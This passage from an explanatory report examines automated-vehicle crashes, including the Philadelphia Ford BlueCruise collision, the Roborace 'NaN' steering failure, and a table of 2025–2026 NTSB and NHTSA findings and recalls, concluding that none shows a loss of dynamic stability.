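The fault is also hard to fix by making the car brake more readily, because radar picks up bridges and other fixed objects, and a false alarm can cause an emergency stop on a motorway. The NTSB says manufacturers may therefore delay or prevent automatic braking when only the radar detects a stationary object. In Philadelphia, the camera system detected no threat, and the combined system's confidence was too low for it to brake. Ford told investigators that it did not expect current systems of this type to recognise a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night at motorway speed.

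The Mach-E had done well in the main safety ratings, but the earlier American tests of automatic braking behind a stopped car went no faster than 25 miles per hour, and the European ones no faster than 50. The NTSB concluded that the warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help in Philadelphia if the Mach-E had kept to the speed limit. A learned controller can fail in the same way when it operates outside the range of its training data.

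A car with a sound controller can also go out of control if the command to the wheels is faulty. In October 2020 a driverless car in the Roborace series turned sharply right at the start of a lap and drove into a wall. A Reddit comment, which The Drive's *why that autonomous race car crashed straight into a wall* attributes to one of the team's engineers, says the steering signal had earlier become "NaN" (not a number), the value computers use for an invalid result. The steering then locked to the right while the acceleration command worked normally. According to the passage quoted in Design Development Today's *driverless race car speeds straight into wall*, the controller was trying to steer left, but the car did not respond.

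This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The Next Web (2020) describes its source only as someone "claiming to be" an engineer, and the team principal said at the time that the cause was not immediately clear. If the account is right, the steering loop was broken before the car moved, so no property of the control law could have prevented the crash. Checking that the steering command was a valid number and that the wheels had followed it might have avoided the crash.

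### What investigators found in 2025 and 2026

Official findings on automated vehicles in these two years mainly concern things the car or its driver failed to notice, predict or obey. The table covers two completed crash investigations, one preliminary finding, two recalls, and two open inquiries by the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

| Case | Problem identified or under investigation |
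|---|---|
| San Antonio, Ford BlueCruise | distracted driver who relied too much on the automation; no response to a stopped car |
| Philadelphia, Ford BlueCruise | impaired and distracted driver, speeding; stopped car detected too late |
| Katy, Texas, Tesla | driver overrode the automation with full accelerator (preliminary) |
| NHTSA inquiry into Tesla, begun in 2024 | no warning to drivers in fog and other poor visibility |
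| NHTSA inquiry into Tesla, begun in 2025 | 58 incidents with reported traffic-law violations |
| Waymo recall, May 2025 | robotaxis hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| Zoox recall, May 2025 | robotaxi wrongly predicted another car's movement |

None of the seven gives a loss of dynamic stability in the automated car as the cause. In the two completed investigations, NTSB attributed the probable cause to the drivers. In Philadelphia, it cited alcohol impairment, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and probable phone use. It also criticised Ford's system for letting drivers look away for too long.

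The crash that looked most like a runaway happened in Texas in June 2026, when a Tesla sped down a residential street at more than 70 miles per hour, jumped a kerb and killed a woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). NHTSA is investigating the crash separately (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

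Seven cases are too few and too different from one another to estimate a rate. The open inquiries may still find other causes, and one inquiry can cover many crashes. NHTSA's broader crash data do not resolve these questions either, because they are probably incomplete. NTSB found that manufacturers differ in how many incidents they report and in how they learn of them. The BlueCruise module in the Philadelphia car kept only two seconds of data from before the impact. If automation hands control to a driver just before a skid, a short record could make it look as if the driver caused the skid.

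Automated cars also rarely drive near the tyre limit, and conventional stability control helps them when they do, so the absence of skids in these cases is weak evidence about how a learned controller would behave in a skid. Its first skid might happen while it is trying to avoid a collision. To move 3 metres sideways and travel straight again within two seconds, a car needs a sideways acceleration of at least 3 m/s². To do so within 1.5 seconds, it needs at least 5.3 m/s², which is too much for a typical wet road, and within one second it needs at least 12 m/s², which is too much even for a dry one.

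The clearest loss of control in the Philadelphia case happened to a human driver. Moments before the Ford arrived, a Hyundai Genesis swerved around the same two stopped cars. It missed them, but its driver lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road.
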